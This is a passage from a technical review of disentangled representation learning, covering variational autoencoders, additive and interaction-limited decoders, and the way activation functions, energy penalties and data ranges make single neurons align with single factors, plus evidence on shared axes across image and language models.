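To test how well existing methods work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with six objectives, six regularisation strengths for each, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, a total of 12,600 combinations. Besides β-VAE and FactorVAE, they tested β-TCVAE, which penalises the same dependence as FactorVAE but estimates it differently, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry. The other two objectives were versions of DIP-VAE,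 which pushes the covariances between coordinates towards zero. Every model had the same convolutional architecture, optimiser, batch size and number of latent coordinates, so the study compares objectives but not architectures.

The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

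This would matter less if the lucky runs could be recognised without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and the reconstruction error, the training objective or several other quantities they tried. Settings that scored well on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 59% of trials on another dataset, and in 55% when disentanglement was also measured with a different score. Their larger 2020 study reached the same conclusions.

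Part of the difficulty is that meeting the training objective did not always produce the desired representation. Researchers usually take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation. Stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended, but made the means more correlated. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlations between the means.

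Locatello and colleagues also tested the common claim that disentangled representations make later tasks easier to learn from few examples. They trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence against the claim, since few of the models were well disentangled and the only later task was to recover the factors themselves. But it does remove one reason to expect training to favour disentanglement, namely its usefulness.

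### Why variational autoencoders often disentangle

Plain variational autoencoders still disentangle more often than expected by chance because of a simplification that researchers made to save computation. The encoder's distribution for a picture, called the posterior, is usually a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so each latent coordinate $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ but no covariance with the other coordinates.

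Without a diagonal posterior, the VAE objective would have no preferred axes. One could rotate every code, build the opposite rotation into the decoder, and get the same value, because the prior $p(z)$ is usually a standard Gaussian, which rotation leaves unchanged. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) shows how the diagonal posterior breaks this symmetry.

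During training, the decoder receives $\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ in coordinate $j$. If the noise is small, it changes the output by about $J\varepsilon$. Here $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix whose column $J_j$ lists how fast each pixel changes with coordinate $j$. Because the noise in different coordinates is independent, it adds on average

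$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2\,\|J_j\|^2$$

to the squared reconstruction error. The network could reduce this error by making the noise smaller, but the other term of the objective charges for precision. For coordinates that carry information, this charge is roughly $-\tfrac12\sum_j\log\sigma_j^2$, apart from a part that depends only on the means. Holding the charge constant fixes the product of the variances. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

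$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2\|J_j\|^2\ \ge\ d\left(\prod_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2\|J_j\|^2\right)^{1/d},$$

with equality when every coordinate contributes the same error. The cheapest arrangement therefore gives the least noise to the coordinates that affect the picture most.

What remains to be minimised is the product of the column lengths. Hadamard's inequality states that

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d}\|J_j\|\ \ge\ \prod_{j=1}^{d}s_j,$$

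where the $s_j$ are the singular values of $J$, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. The two sides are equal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. Rotating the latent space changes the column lengths but leaves the singular values alone, so the cheapest rotation is one that makes the columns orthogonal.

Suppose that a unit change in the disc's colour shifts the pixels by a vector of length 4, a unit change in its position shifts them by a perpendicular vector of length 1, and the product of the two noise variances is 1. If each latent coordinate carries one factor, the smallest possible error is $2\cdot4\cdot1=8$. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both columns have length $\sqrt{8.5}$ and the smallest error is 17, so the objective favours the axis-aligned code. If both shifts had length 1, the smallest error would be 2 for either code, and the objective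 would favour neither. If the shifts were not perpendicular, the code with the smallest error would follow the principal directions of the picture's local variation instead of the factors.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by allowing the posterior a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, this change lowered a β-VAE's disentanglement score from 0.33 with the usual diagonal posterior to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. The decoder's columns also became much less orthogonal, almost as far from orthogonal as a random decoder's. The diagonal posterior thus gives the code a privileged basis, meaning that the design treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Nonnegative activations can do the same in other networks.

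### Why the effect is unreliable

The derivation above treats the noise as small and the decoder as locally linear. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* replaces the approximation with an exact identity. For a decoder $D$ with Gaussian output noise of variance $s^2$, the best posterior covariance $\Sigma_x$ for a picture $x$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\!\left[J^{\top}J-(x-D(z))^{\top}H\right],$$

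where $H$ contains the decoder's second derivatives. The covariance on the left is diagonal by design, so training pushes the average on the right towards a diagonal matrix as well. When $J^\top J$ is diagonal, the columns of $J$ are orthogonal.

Disentanglement here means that the distribution of the noiseless outputs splits into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one latent coordinate. This holds if and only if, almost everywhere, the decoder's Jacobian has orthogonal columns and how strongly each coordinate affects the output does not depend on the other coordinates. A disc that varies in size and colour breaks the second condition, because recolouring a large disc changes more pixels than recolouring a small one.

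The identity encourages these conditions without enforcing them. It constrains an average over the posterior rather than each point, and it constrains the sum of two terms whose off-diagonal entries could cancel. Even where both terms are diagonal, the second condition follows only approximately. The paper suggests that these gaps explain the inconsistent results of Locatello and colleagues.

By the same identity, a larger $\beta$ means more assumed noise and therefore wider posteriors, which spread the pressure over more of the latent space but make the pictures blurrier. In the paper's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with $\beta$ when the posteriors were diagonal and showed no clear trend otherwise. Starting with $\beta=1$ and reducing it to 0.001 during training gave both sharp pictures and good disentanglement.

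If the true generator and a learned decoder both meet the two conditions and produce the same distribution, the decoder recovers the true factors up to their order and sign, provided that the distribution's curvature differs between directions. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem's alternative decoders generally violate the conditions.

Real data may not meet them, however, and the standard test datasets may be unusually favourable. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, trained a network to add faint patterns to the pictures in two of these datasets. The patterns left the factors unchanged but let a variational autoencoder reach a lower loss with an entangled code. On the Shapes3D dataset, the β-VAE's mutual information gap fell from 0.60 to 0.09, whereas random noise of the same maximum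 size left it at 0.66. The other three variational methods also lost more than half of their scores. A contrastive method that relies on the order of pictures in time was unaffected (0.44 before the change, 0.47 after). The success of variational autoencoders on these benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the designers' chosen factors happening to match the directions in which the pictures vary most.

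### Additive decoders

A restriction on the decoder can give a firmer guarantee than noise in the code. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that divide the latent variables into blocks and add up one function of each block:

$$D(z)=\sum_{B}D_B(z_B).$$

In a picture of two balls, for instance, one block can hold the first ball's coordinates and another the second's. Each function renders one ball, and the picture is the sum of the functions' outputs.

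To see why this helps, take two blocks with one latent variable each. Let $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ be the learned variables, and write each true one as a function of them, $z_k=v_k(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)$. A learned decoder that reconstructs every picture must agree with the true one. Because the learned decoder is additive, its mixed second derivative with respect to $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ is zero. The chain rule then gives

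$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[D_k''(z_k)\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\hat z_1}\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\hat z_2}+D_k'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_k}{\partial\hat z_1\,\partial\hat z_2}\right]=0.$$

The derivatives $D_k'$ and $D_k''$ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If these four vectors are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero, including the product of the two first derivatives of $v_k$. Near any given picture, each true variable can therefore depend on only one learned variable.

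Lachapelle and colleagues call the independence condition sufficient nonlinearity. A linear decoder fails it because its second derivatives are zero. With such a decoder, any invertible mixture of the latent variables would fit equally well. The theorem also requires the true decoder to be additive and smoothly invertible, reconstruction to be perfect, and the learned code to have the right number of dimensions. For the match between learned and true blocks to be the same for all pictures, the latent values seen in training must form one connected region, and each block's function must be invertible by itself. Otherwise two learned blocks might, for example, swap roles between separate regions.

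Under these conditions, the learned blocks match the true ones up to reordering and an invertible transformation within each block. The factors need not be independent, which is an advantage over methods that enforce independence. However, the variables inside a block can remain entangled. Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer kinds of image.

An additive decoder can also generate combinations absent from its training data. In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, but no training picture showed both in the upper half. The decoder still learned to draw each ball at every height, so adding two high balls produced a correct new picture. Disentanglement alone would not ensure this, because an unrestricted decoder could separate the balls on the training pictures and still produce arbitrary output for other combinations.

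Over ten random starts, the average rank correlation between the learned and true heights was 0.92 with an additive decoder and 0.71 with an unrestricted one. On the pictures with both balls high, the averages were 0.90 and 0.74. Both decoders reconstructed the training pictures well, so the difference came from the restriction rather than from a better fit.

Additivity is a severe restriction, however. An additive decoder cannot represent one ball hiding another. It could separate two discs from each other, but it would have to keep each disc's colour and position in the same block, because recolouring a disc affects a pixel only if the disc covers it.

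### Allowing limited interaction

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes additivity, starting from the idea that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, whereas moving the whole car leaves the street intact, even if the car's reflection in a window changes.

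Brady and colleagues measure the complexity of an interaction between blocks of latent variables by the order of the derivatives it affects. At order 0, at most one block affects each pixel at any given latent values. At order 1, all second derivatives across blocks are zero, which makes the decoder additive. At order 2, the decoder can also contain products of two latent variables from different blocks, with each product multiplied by a fixed pattern of pixels. They prove that, for orders 0, 1 and 2, a model recovers the blocks and generalises to new combinations if interactions within each block have a higher order than those between blocks and some technical conditions hold. The disc's colour and position still fall outside the theorem, because recolouring the disc changes a pixel only while the disc covers it, and a product of two variables cannot reproduce that effect.

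Their experiments bear directly on transformers. They trained a transformer autoencoder to reconstruct pictures of several objects, with the code divided into slots, each meant for one object. In the decoder, each pixel gathers information from the slots through attention. If $A_{lk}$ is the weight that pixel $l$ gives to slot $k$, then the penalty

$$\sum_l\sum_{j<k}A_{lj}A_{lk}$$

is zero only when every pixel attends to a single slot. Brady and colleagues combined it with the variational term, which discourages the use of unnecessary latent dimensions. The table gives their score, in per cent, for how far each pixel depends on only one slot.

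| Penalties in training | Sprites (simple shapes) | CLEVR6 (rendered 3D objects) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention penalty only | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Variational term only | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| Both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

The transformer spread single objects over several slots when it was trained only for reconstruction. The architecture made separation possible, but most of the improvement came from the variational term in the objective. On CLEVR6, the attention penalty helped only when the variational term was also present. Each setting had only three seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gap between using neither penalty and using both is large on each dataset.

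### Combining several biases

Since each of these biases leaves some ambiguity, combining them might narrow the set of solutions further. *Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines three in a single autoencoder. The first restricts each latent coordinate to 12 evenly spaced values, so the code forms a grid and can carry only a limited amount of information. The second penalises statistical dependence between coordinates, and the third penalises mixed second derivatives in the decoder. If every mixed derivative of the output were zero, the decoder would be additive with one coordinate per block.

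Combining existing versions of the three brought almost no benefit over quantisation alone. One reason is that a network can shrink the usual derivative penalty by enlarging its latent values or reducing its activations, without changing how the factors interact. Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust each second derivative for the spread of the latent values, then divide the squared mixed derivatives by the sum of all the squared second derivatives. Rescaling then has no effect on the penalty. They also fix the 12 values in advance, which removes two terms from the objective.

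The table shows averages over four image datasets. InfoM measures how far each latent coordinate carries information about only one factor.

| Model | InfoM | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Earlier quantised autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Three biases in their existing forms | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Tripod without the derivative penalty | 0.70 | 0.56 |
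| Tripod without the independence penalty | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Tripod with 144 values per coordinate | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Finer quantisation harmed Tripod more than removing either penalty did, which suggests that the limit on information matters most. However, the ablated versions kept the settings tuned for the full model, so retuning might have narrowed the gaps. Hsu and colleagues also tuned the settings for each dataset and chose each run's best checkpoint using the true factors. Tripod therefore learns without labels but still relies on them for model selection, the problem that Locatello and colleagues left unsolved.

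### Training on recombined pictures

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) moves the bias out of the architecture and into rules for recombining pictures. The method encodes two pictures, exchanges some of their latent variables, and decodes the result. For attributes such as colour, a variable can replace only the one in the same position, since a face, for example, needs exactly one nose. For objects, any variable can replace any other. The same network can therefore learn attributes, objects or both, depending on the rule.

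Training applies two losses to each recombined image. The first uses a frozen diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images, to make the recombined image more realistic. With this loss alone, the decoder could ignore the code and produce any realistic image. The second loss therefore re-encodes the image and pushes the resulting code closer to the recombined code than to the codes of other images. For attributes, Jung and colleagues report the best DCI scores among the methods they compared, and for objects they report results close to the best.

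The impossibility theorem still applies to these losses. When the factors are independent, the coordinates of the scrambled code $f(z)$ are also independent, so swapping them between two pictures always gives another valid code. The matching decoder turns that code into a realistic picture, and the encoder recovers the code exactly. An entangled solution can therefore satisfy both losses perfectly. If the method tends to find disentangled solutions in practice, something else must contribute, such as the networks' bias toward simpler functions.

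*Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) builds on a method that splits a picture into components and represents each with a diffusion model, and adds feedback on the recombined pictures during training. It argues that finding the right structure often takes external feedback on whether a recombination corresponds to a plausible intervention. Feedback on realism alone could not get around the theorem, but feedback that depended on the true factors could, for instance by rejecting a recombination that changed two of them at once.

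### What the proofs assume about the data

The positive results all assume that a smooth generator produces the data from continuous latent variables. The results for additive decoders and limited interaction also require the generator to be invertible, so that each image determines its latent values exactly. These assumptions suit rendered images of a few objects, where a small change in position or colour changes the pixels only slightly.

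Text does not meet the assumptions of these proofs. They all rely on derivatives of the output with respect to the latent variables, and these derivatives do not exist for text because tokens are discrete. Many of the latent variables behind text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, are probably discrete as well, and Lachapelle and colleagues note that discrete latent variables violate their condition on the training data. The mapping from latent variables to text is also not invertible, because the same sentence can come from different intentions or describe different situations.

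A standard language model has no decoder that reconstructs its input from a short code. Its objective also does not add independent noise to each coordinate of the residual stream, so the argument from the diagonal posterior gives no reason for its factors to line up with neurons. Attention resembles an additive decoder in that it sums contributions from different positions, but later layers process the sum nonlinearly, and nothing in the architecture assigns a block of the residual stream to each factor. Theorems about what classifiers and language models must learn therefore start from the conditional probabilities of labels or tokens instead of a smooth generator.

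## When do single neurons come to stand for single factors?

A variational autoencoder has a privileged basis because of its diagonal posterior. In most other networks, the neuron axes are special because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Whether single neurons then represent single factors depends on the shape of that function, what else training penalises, and which combinations of factor values occur in the data.

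### Why activation functions single out the neuron axes

Without a nonlinearity, the neuron axes would be arbitrary, as they are in a variational autoencoder without a diagonal posterior. If one layer computes $z=W_1x$ and the next computes $W_2z$, replacing the weights with $RW_1$ and $W_2R^{-1}$ gives the same output for any rotation $R$.

A nonlinearity applied to each coordinate breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. But rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ again, because the rotated vector $(\sqrt2,\,0)$ has no negative entry for ReLU to remove. The next layer can compensate for a reordering of the neurons but not, in general, for a rotation.

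*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that the hidden neurons of a transformer's feedforward blocks have a privileged basis for this reason, but that the residual stream has none by design, because the linear maps that read from it and write to it can absorb any rotation. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. In particular, a network in superposition has too many features for each to have its own neuron.

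In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether a trained network depends on its neuron axes. They started with a convolutional network that classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's output before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they froze the same layers at random weights, so the later layers rely on the particular axes that training found.

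### The energy cost of mixing factors

ReLU also prevents activity from falling below zero, just as the firing rates of biological neurons cannot be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that this limit favours single-factor neurons in linear codes if there is also a penalty on the mean squared activity summed over all neurons.

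If a neuron has activity $w\cdot s+b$, where the factors $s$ have mean zero, the smallest bias that keeps the activity nonnegative is $b=-\min(w\cdot s)$. This gives the lowest possible mean squared activity, $\text{Var}(w\cdot s)+b^2$. If the neuron mixes two independent factors, both inputs will sometimes be at their lowest together, so the bias must offset the sum of their minimums. Two separate neurons each need to offset only one minimum, and the sum of their squared biases is smaller than the square of the mixed neuron's bias.

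Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that each has a variance of 1/3. Separate neurons have the activities $s_1+1$ and $s_2+1$ and cost

$$2\left(\tfrac13+1\right)\approx2.67.$$

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the activities are $\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2$ and $\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2$, which cost

$$2\left(\tfrac13+2\right)\approx4.67.$$

Both codes hold the same information and need equally large readout weights. The whole difference comes from the biases.

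A network could also save energy by shrinking all its activity and enlarging the weights that read it, so the theory must also limit the weights. With that limit, Whittington and colleagues extended the result to networks that receive only a linear mixture of the factors, $x=Ds$. Among linear, nonnegative codes that predict $x$ exactly and have readout weights of a fixed total size, those that use the least energy represent at most one factor per neuron, provided that the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and equally long. The published theorem omitted some of these assumptions, such as the linearity of the code, and was false without them. A corrected version adds them and gives a counterexample to the original statement.

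In experiments by Whittington and colleagues, a linear network with one hidden layer learned a separate group of neurons for each of six factors. The network mixed the factors when they removed nonnegativity, the activity penalty or the weight penalty, and a penalty that favours sparse activity did not separate them. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the factors, a network with five hidden layers mixed the factors in its early layers and separated them only in the later ones. Adding a ReLU to the code of a β-VAE raised its mutual information gap on the Shapes3D dataset.

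### Independent ranges instead of independent factors

Statistical independence matters to the argument mainly because it ensures that both factors can take their lowest values at the same time. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that strongly dependent factors can still be represented by separate neurons, as long as their extreme values occur in all combinations.

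Suppose that $(s_1,s_2)$ is uniform over the diamond $|s_1|+|s_2|\le1$. The factors are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1/6. Each still ranges from −1 to 1, but when one is at −1 the other must be 0. Separate neurons still need biases of 1, whereas the rotated neurons need only $1/\sqrt2$, since $s_1+s_2$ never falls below −1, so mixing the factors now requires less activity.

| Values of the two factors | Cost of separate neurons | Cost of neurons rotated by 45 degrees |
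|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform over the square | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Uniform over the diamond | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 90% of the time | 4 | 6 |

In the last row the factors have a correlation of 0.8, but all four corners of the square occur, so separate neurons remain cheaper.

The general condition applies to any finite dataset. After shifting each factor to mean zero and choosing its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the best code has single-factor neurons exactly when every mixture $w$ that involves more than one factor satisfies

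$$\left(\min w\cdot s\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle s_js_k\rangle>\sum_j\left(w_j\min s_j\right)^2,$$

where the minima run over the data and the angle brackets denote averages. For two uncorrelated factors with minima of −1, this means that the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every point, must enclose the circle of radius 1. The square encloses the circle and the diamond does not. If one cuts the corners off the square so that $|s_1|+|s_2|\le r$, separate neurons stay cheaper until $r$ falls below $\sqrt2$.

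A single data point can therefore determine which code is best. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this with a dataset in which removing one corner point turned single-factor neurons into mixed ones. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they let the network trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very rare points.

The theorem covers linear autoencoders, but the same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one task, an image had a single bright pixel, and the network reported which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places it occupied within that region. The hidden layer used different neurons for the two answers when it had a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Removing corner combinations from the data produced mixed neurons, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the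 answers without removing the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners, when both changes made the answers equally dependent on each other. The same ordering appeared in an image autoencoder with a quantised code, the type of model that Tripod extends.

Recurrent networks gave similar results. Dorrell and colleagues studied linear recurrent networks that produce two cosine waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, they never both equal −1, because $\cos2\theta=1$ whenever $\cos\theta=-1$. Without that extreme combination, single neurons mixed the waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks represented them in separate neurons. The same was true of recurrent networks with ReLU.

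The theory may also explain two recordings from rodents that seem to conflict. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced positions in a room. In one experiment, they still encoded position alone after the researchers introduced rewards, while in the other, their firing positions shifted towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues point out that every combination of reward and position was possible in the first experiment, though some were much more common, whereas some combinations were impossible in the second. Their simulated networks used separate neurons for position and reward, except when the rewards were in the same places in every simulated room.

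They also found that researchers can mistake single-factor neurons for mixed ones when an analysis leaves out a factor. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. When the analysis included only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both of them.

### Tanh and ReLU

Ordinary training often uses ReLU and penalizes large weights, but it seldom penalizes activity. Without an activity penalty, ReLU can make a representation less disentangled than other activation functions do, at least by measures that don't depend on how factors align with individual neurons. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared ReLU with Tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*.

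Their basic network had one hidden layer and received noisy samples from four clusters at random locations. It had to give one label to the first two clusters and another to the last two. They measured the parallelism score, cross-condition generalisation, and how closely the similarities between hidden activations matched those between inputs and those between labels. They also tested whether a linear classifier could separate the clusters along divisions that the network had not learned.

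Both the Tanh and ReLU networks made the trained label easy to decode. The Tanh networks had higher parallelism and generalisation scores, and their activations came to resemble the labels. The ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement. During training, ways of dividing the clusters that the networks were not trained on became harder to decode from Tanh networks and easier from ReLU networks.

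The difference comes from how a hidden neuron's input weights change. For an activation function $f$, the update is

$$\Delta w=\sum_i\epsilon_i\,f'(w\cdot x_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the output error on input $x_i$ multiplied by the neuron's output weight. The slope $f'$ of a ReLU is 1 for inputs that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. A neuron that happens to respond to one cluster therefore learns only from that cluster and becomes more specialised. The slope of Tanh is small wherever the neuron already responds strongly, in either direction. Its updates come mostly from the inputs to which it responds weakly, which evens out its responses to clusters with the same label.

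Alleman and colleagues then tested this explanation by modifying the functions. Their results show that levelling off on both sides matters most. A ReLU capped at 1, which has this property, behaved almost exactly like Tanh, whereas shifting a ReLU so that it was linear around zero made its representations resemble the labels only modestly more.

The advantage of Tanh over ReLU has limits. When the labels formed an exclusive-or problem, in which no linear boundary in the input separates them, neither Tanh nor ReLU produced a disentangled hidden layer. Tanh networks learned disentangled representations once the classes were slightly separable, but with enough noise in the training inputs they preserved the input geometry, as ReLU networks do. With many labels at once, the parallelism scores fell because the labels themselves no longer had a simple geometry. Tanh and ReLU differed in the same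 direction in deeper networks and in convolutional networks trained on photographs, though the size of the difference varied.

In a version with two labels, each of the four clusters had its own combination, much as a disc might be red or blue and on the left or right. In the ReLU networks, about half the hidden neurons each responded mainly to one combination. The corresponding Tanh neurons responded positively to the combination that matched both of their output weights, negatively to its opposite and hardly at all to the other two, roughly as a weighted sum of the two labels would. Tanh thus produced a code closer to the orthogonal grade of disentanglement, but many of its neurons still carried both factors.

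This does not contradict the energy argument, which concerns axis alignment and depends on a penalty that these networks lacked. Disentangling the labels can also mean discarding everything else. A network trained on only one label gets high scores when it discards the differences within each class, but its representation may then be less useful for a task that needs those differences.

### Moving or removing the special directions

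If activation functions cause alignment with the neuron axes, changing the directions along which they act should change the alignment. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this in small autoencoders by applying Tanh along directions other than the neuron axes. In one network with 24 neurons, Tanh acted along 48 directions, and after training the activations clustered around some of these directions instead of the neuron axes.

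A second study removed the special directions altogether. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), the usual Tanh is compared with a version that rescales the whole activation vector according to its length:

$$f(z)=\tanh(\|z\|)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

The two functions agree along every neuron axis, but the second acts the same way in every direction, so $f(Rz)=Rf(z)$ for any rotation $R$. The autoencoders reconstructed CIFAR images through a layer of 18 neurons. No activation function came before this layer, so any clusters had to come from the encoder adapting during training to the functions in later layers.

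With ordinary Tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the neuron axes or diagonally between them. The number of activations close to a plane through two neuron axes, pooled over all pairs of axes, typically rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training. With the rotation-symmetric function, it stayed near 2,000, and the activations spread out more smoothly. Deeper networks with this function formed some clusters, but these did not line up with the axes. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, showed the same contrast with its rotation-symmetric counterpart.

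Since the networks differed only in the activation function, this is good evidence that the function causes the alignment. It is weaker evidence about disentanglement, because the comparison relies mostly on visual inspection of plots from a few small networks and includes no test of whether the beams correspond to factors. A beam along a diagonal also activates two neurons rather than one.

### Bilinear and gated layers

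A bilinear layer has no activation function of the usual kind. It computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies them neuron by neuron:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results element by element. The gated layers SwiGLU and GeGLU, common in recent language models, do the same after passing one of the two maps through a smooth nonlinearity. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared these three designs with ReLU, Tanh and Sigmoid, using the same number of parameters and optimisation settings.

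They argue that bilinear layers learn the separate components of a task independently. Any weighted sum of the layer's outputs has the form $x^\top Qx$, where the matrix $Q$ describes how pairs of inputs interact. Let the target be $Q^*=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$, with perpendicular vectors $u_i$ and likewise $v_i$, and suppose that the learned matrix already has the form $Q=\sum_ic_iu_iv_i^\top$. Gradient descent with very small steps on the squared difference between the matrices then gives

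$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=-(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i-\sigma_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the two sets of weights already represent component $i$. No component's equation contains another component's error, so changing one leaves the others alone.

The derivation assumes that the learned components start aligned with the true ones, which small starting weights achieve only approximately. It also follows earlier work on linear networks with two layers of weights, so it does not by itself show that multiplication separates components better than ReLU.

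The experiments are stronger evidence. In one, the input had three parts, and the target was $x_1^\top Ax_2+x_2^\top Bx_3$, so both terms used $x_2$. In the bilinear network, many neurons were inactive, and each active neuron served only one of the two terms. Most ReLU neurons responded to all three parts. Nema and colleagues could prune neurons from the bilinear network to remove nearly all of the first term while keeping over 90% of the accuracy on the second. Pruning the ReLU network degraded both terms together.

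Bilinear networks also did better on other algebraic tasks. Networks learned to move one step around a cycle of 400 states, then applied that step repeatedly. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, whereas those with ReLU, Tanh or Sigmoid failed within ten. For addition modulo 97, the networks were compared by entropy, which measures how evenly each learned operation spread over the possible frequencies. The correct operation has an entropy of $\log97$, about 4.6. The bilinear networks fell short of this at about 3.5, but came closer than the ReLU networks, which stayed below 2.

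These tasks suit bilinear layers unusually well because such a layer computes products of its inputs directly, while a ReLU network has to approximate them with many neurons. Nema and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to perception or other tasks that lack a clear algebraic structure. The comparison shows that an architecture can separate components when its basic operation matches the way the task combines them.

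### Do trained networks share their axes?

If architecture and task together determined what each neuron represents, networks trained from different random starts should develop the same neurons, apart from their order. To test this in image classifiers, Brown and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another as closely as possible, then measured the correlation between matched neurons. The correlation hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

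Together with the rotation experiment, this suggests that a network needs a suitable set of axes, but that many sets would work. Which set it uses seems to depend partly on its early layers. When a second network reused two frozen blocks from the first, the neurons in its other layers matched the first network's much better. This held for both a modern convolutional design and vision transformers.

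Individual neurons appear more consistent across networks when the baseline is a random rotation of a trained network's activations rather than an untrained network. Rotation changes the axes but preserves all distances between activations. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, report that Khosla and colleagues applied this test to vision and hearing networks and to sensory areas of the brain. The original axes matched across systems better than rotated ones did, and came fairly close to the best match that any rotation could achieve. Two networks can therefore share more neurons than chance would predict and still differ in most of them.

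De Varda and colleagues applied the test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. They used some of 627 sentences to match each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation between the matched units on the remaining sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models.

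The original axes also matched brain activity better. When the researchers rotated the models' activations, correlations with the brain responses of people reading the same sentences fell by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. Before rotation, single units were also better aligned with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. However, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes in every comparison, and much better for other models and linguistic properties. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical.

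This is surprising because the architecture of a residual stream should leave its axes arbitrary. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models, averaging 0.003, and grew to only 0.014 by the end of training. It also appeared in Mamba, a sequence model without attention. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the optimiser Adam rather than the transformer design, because Adam scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the coordinates differently from other directions. They did not test this by training models with another optimiser.

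### Does the task fix the axes?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a different explanation in *Contravariance Theory*, in which hard tasks have so few solutions that separately trained networks have to use the same axes. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons match except for their order and scale.

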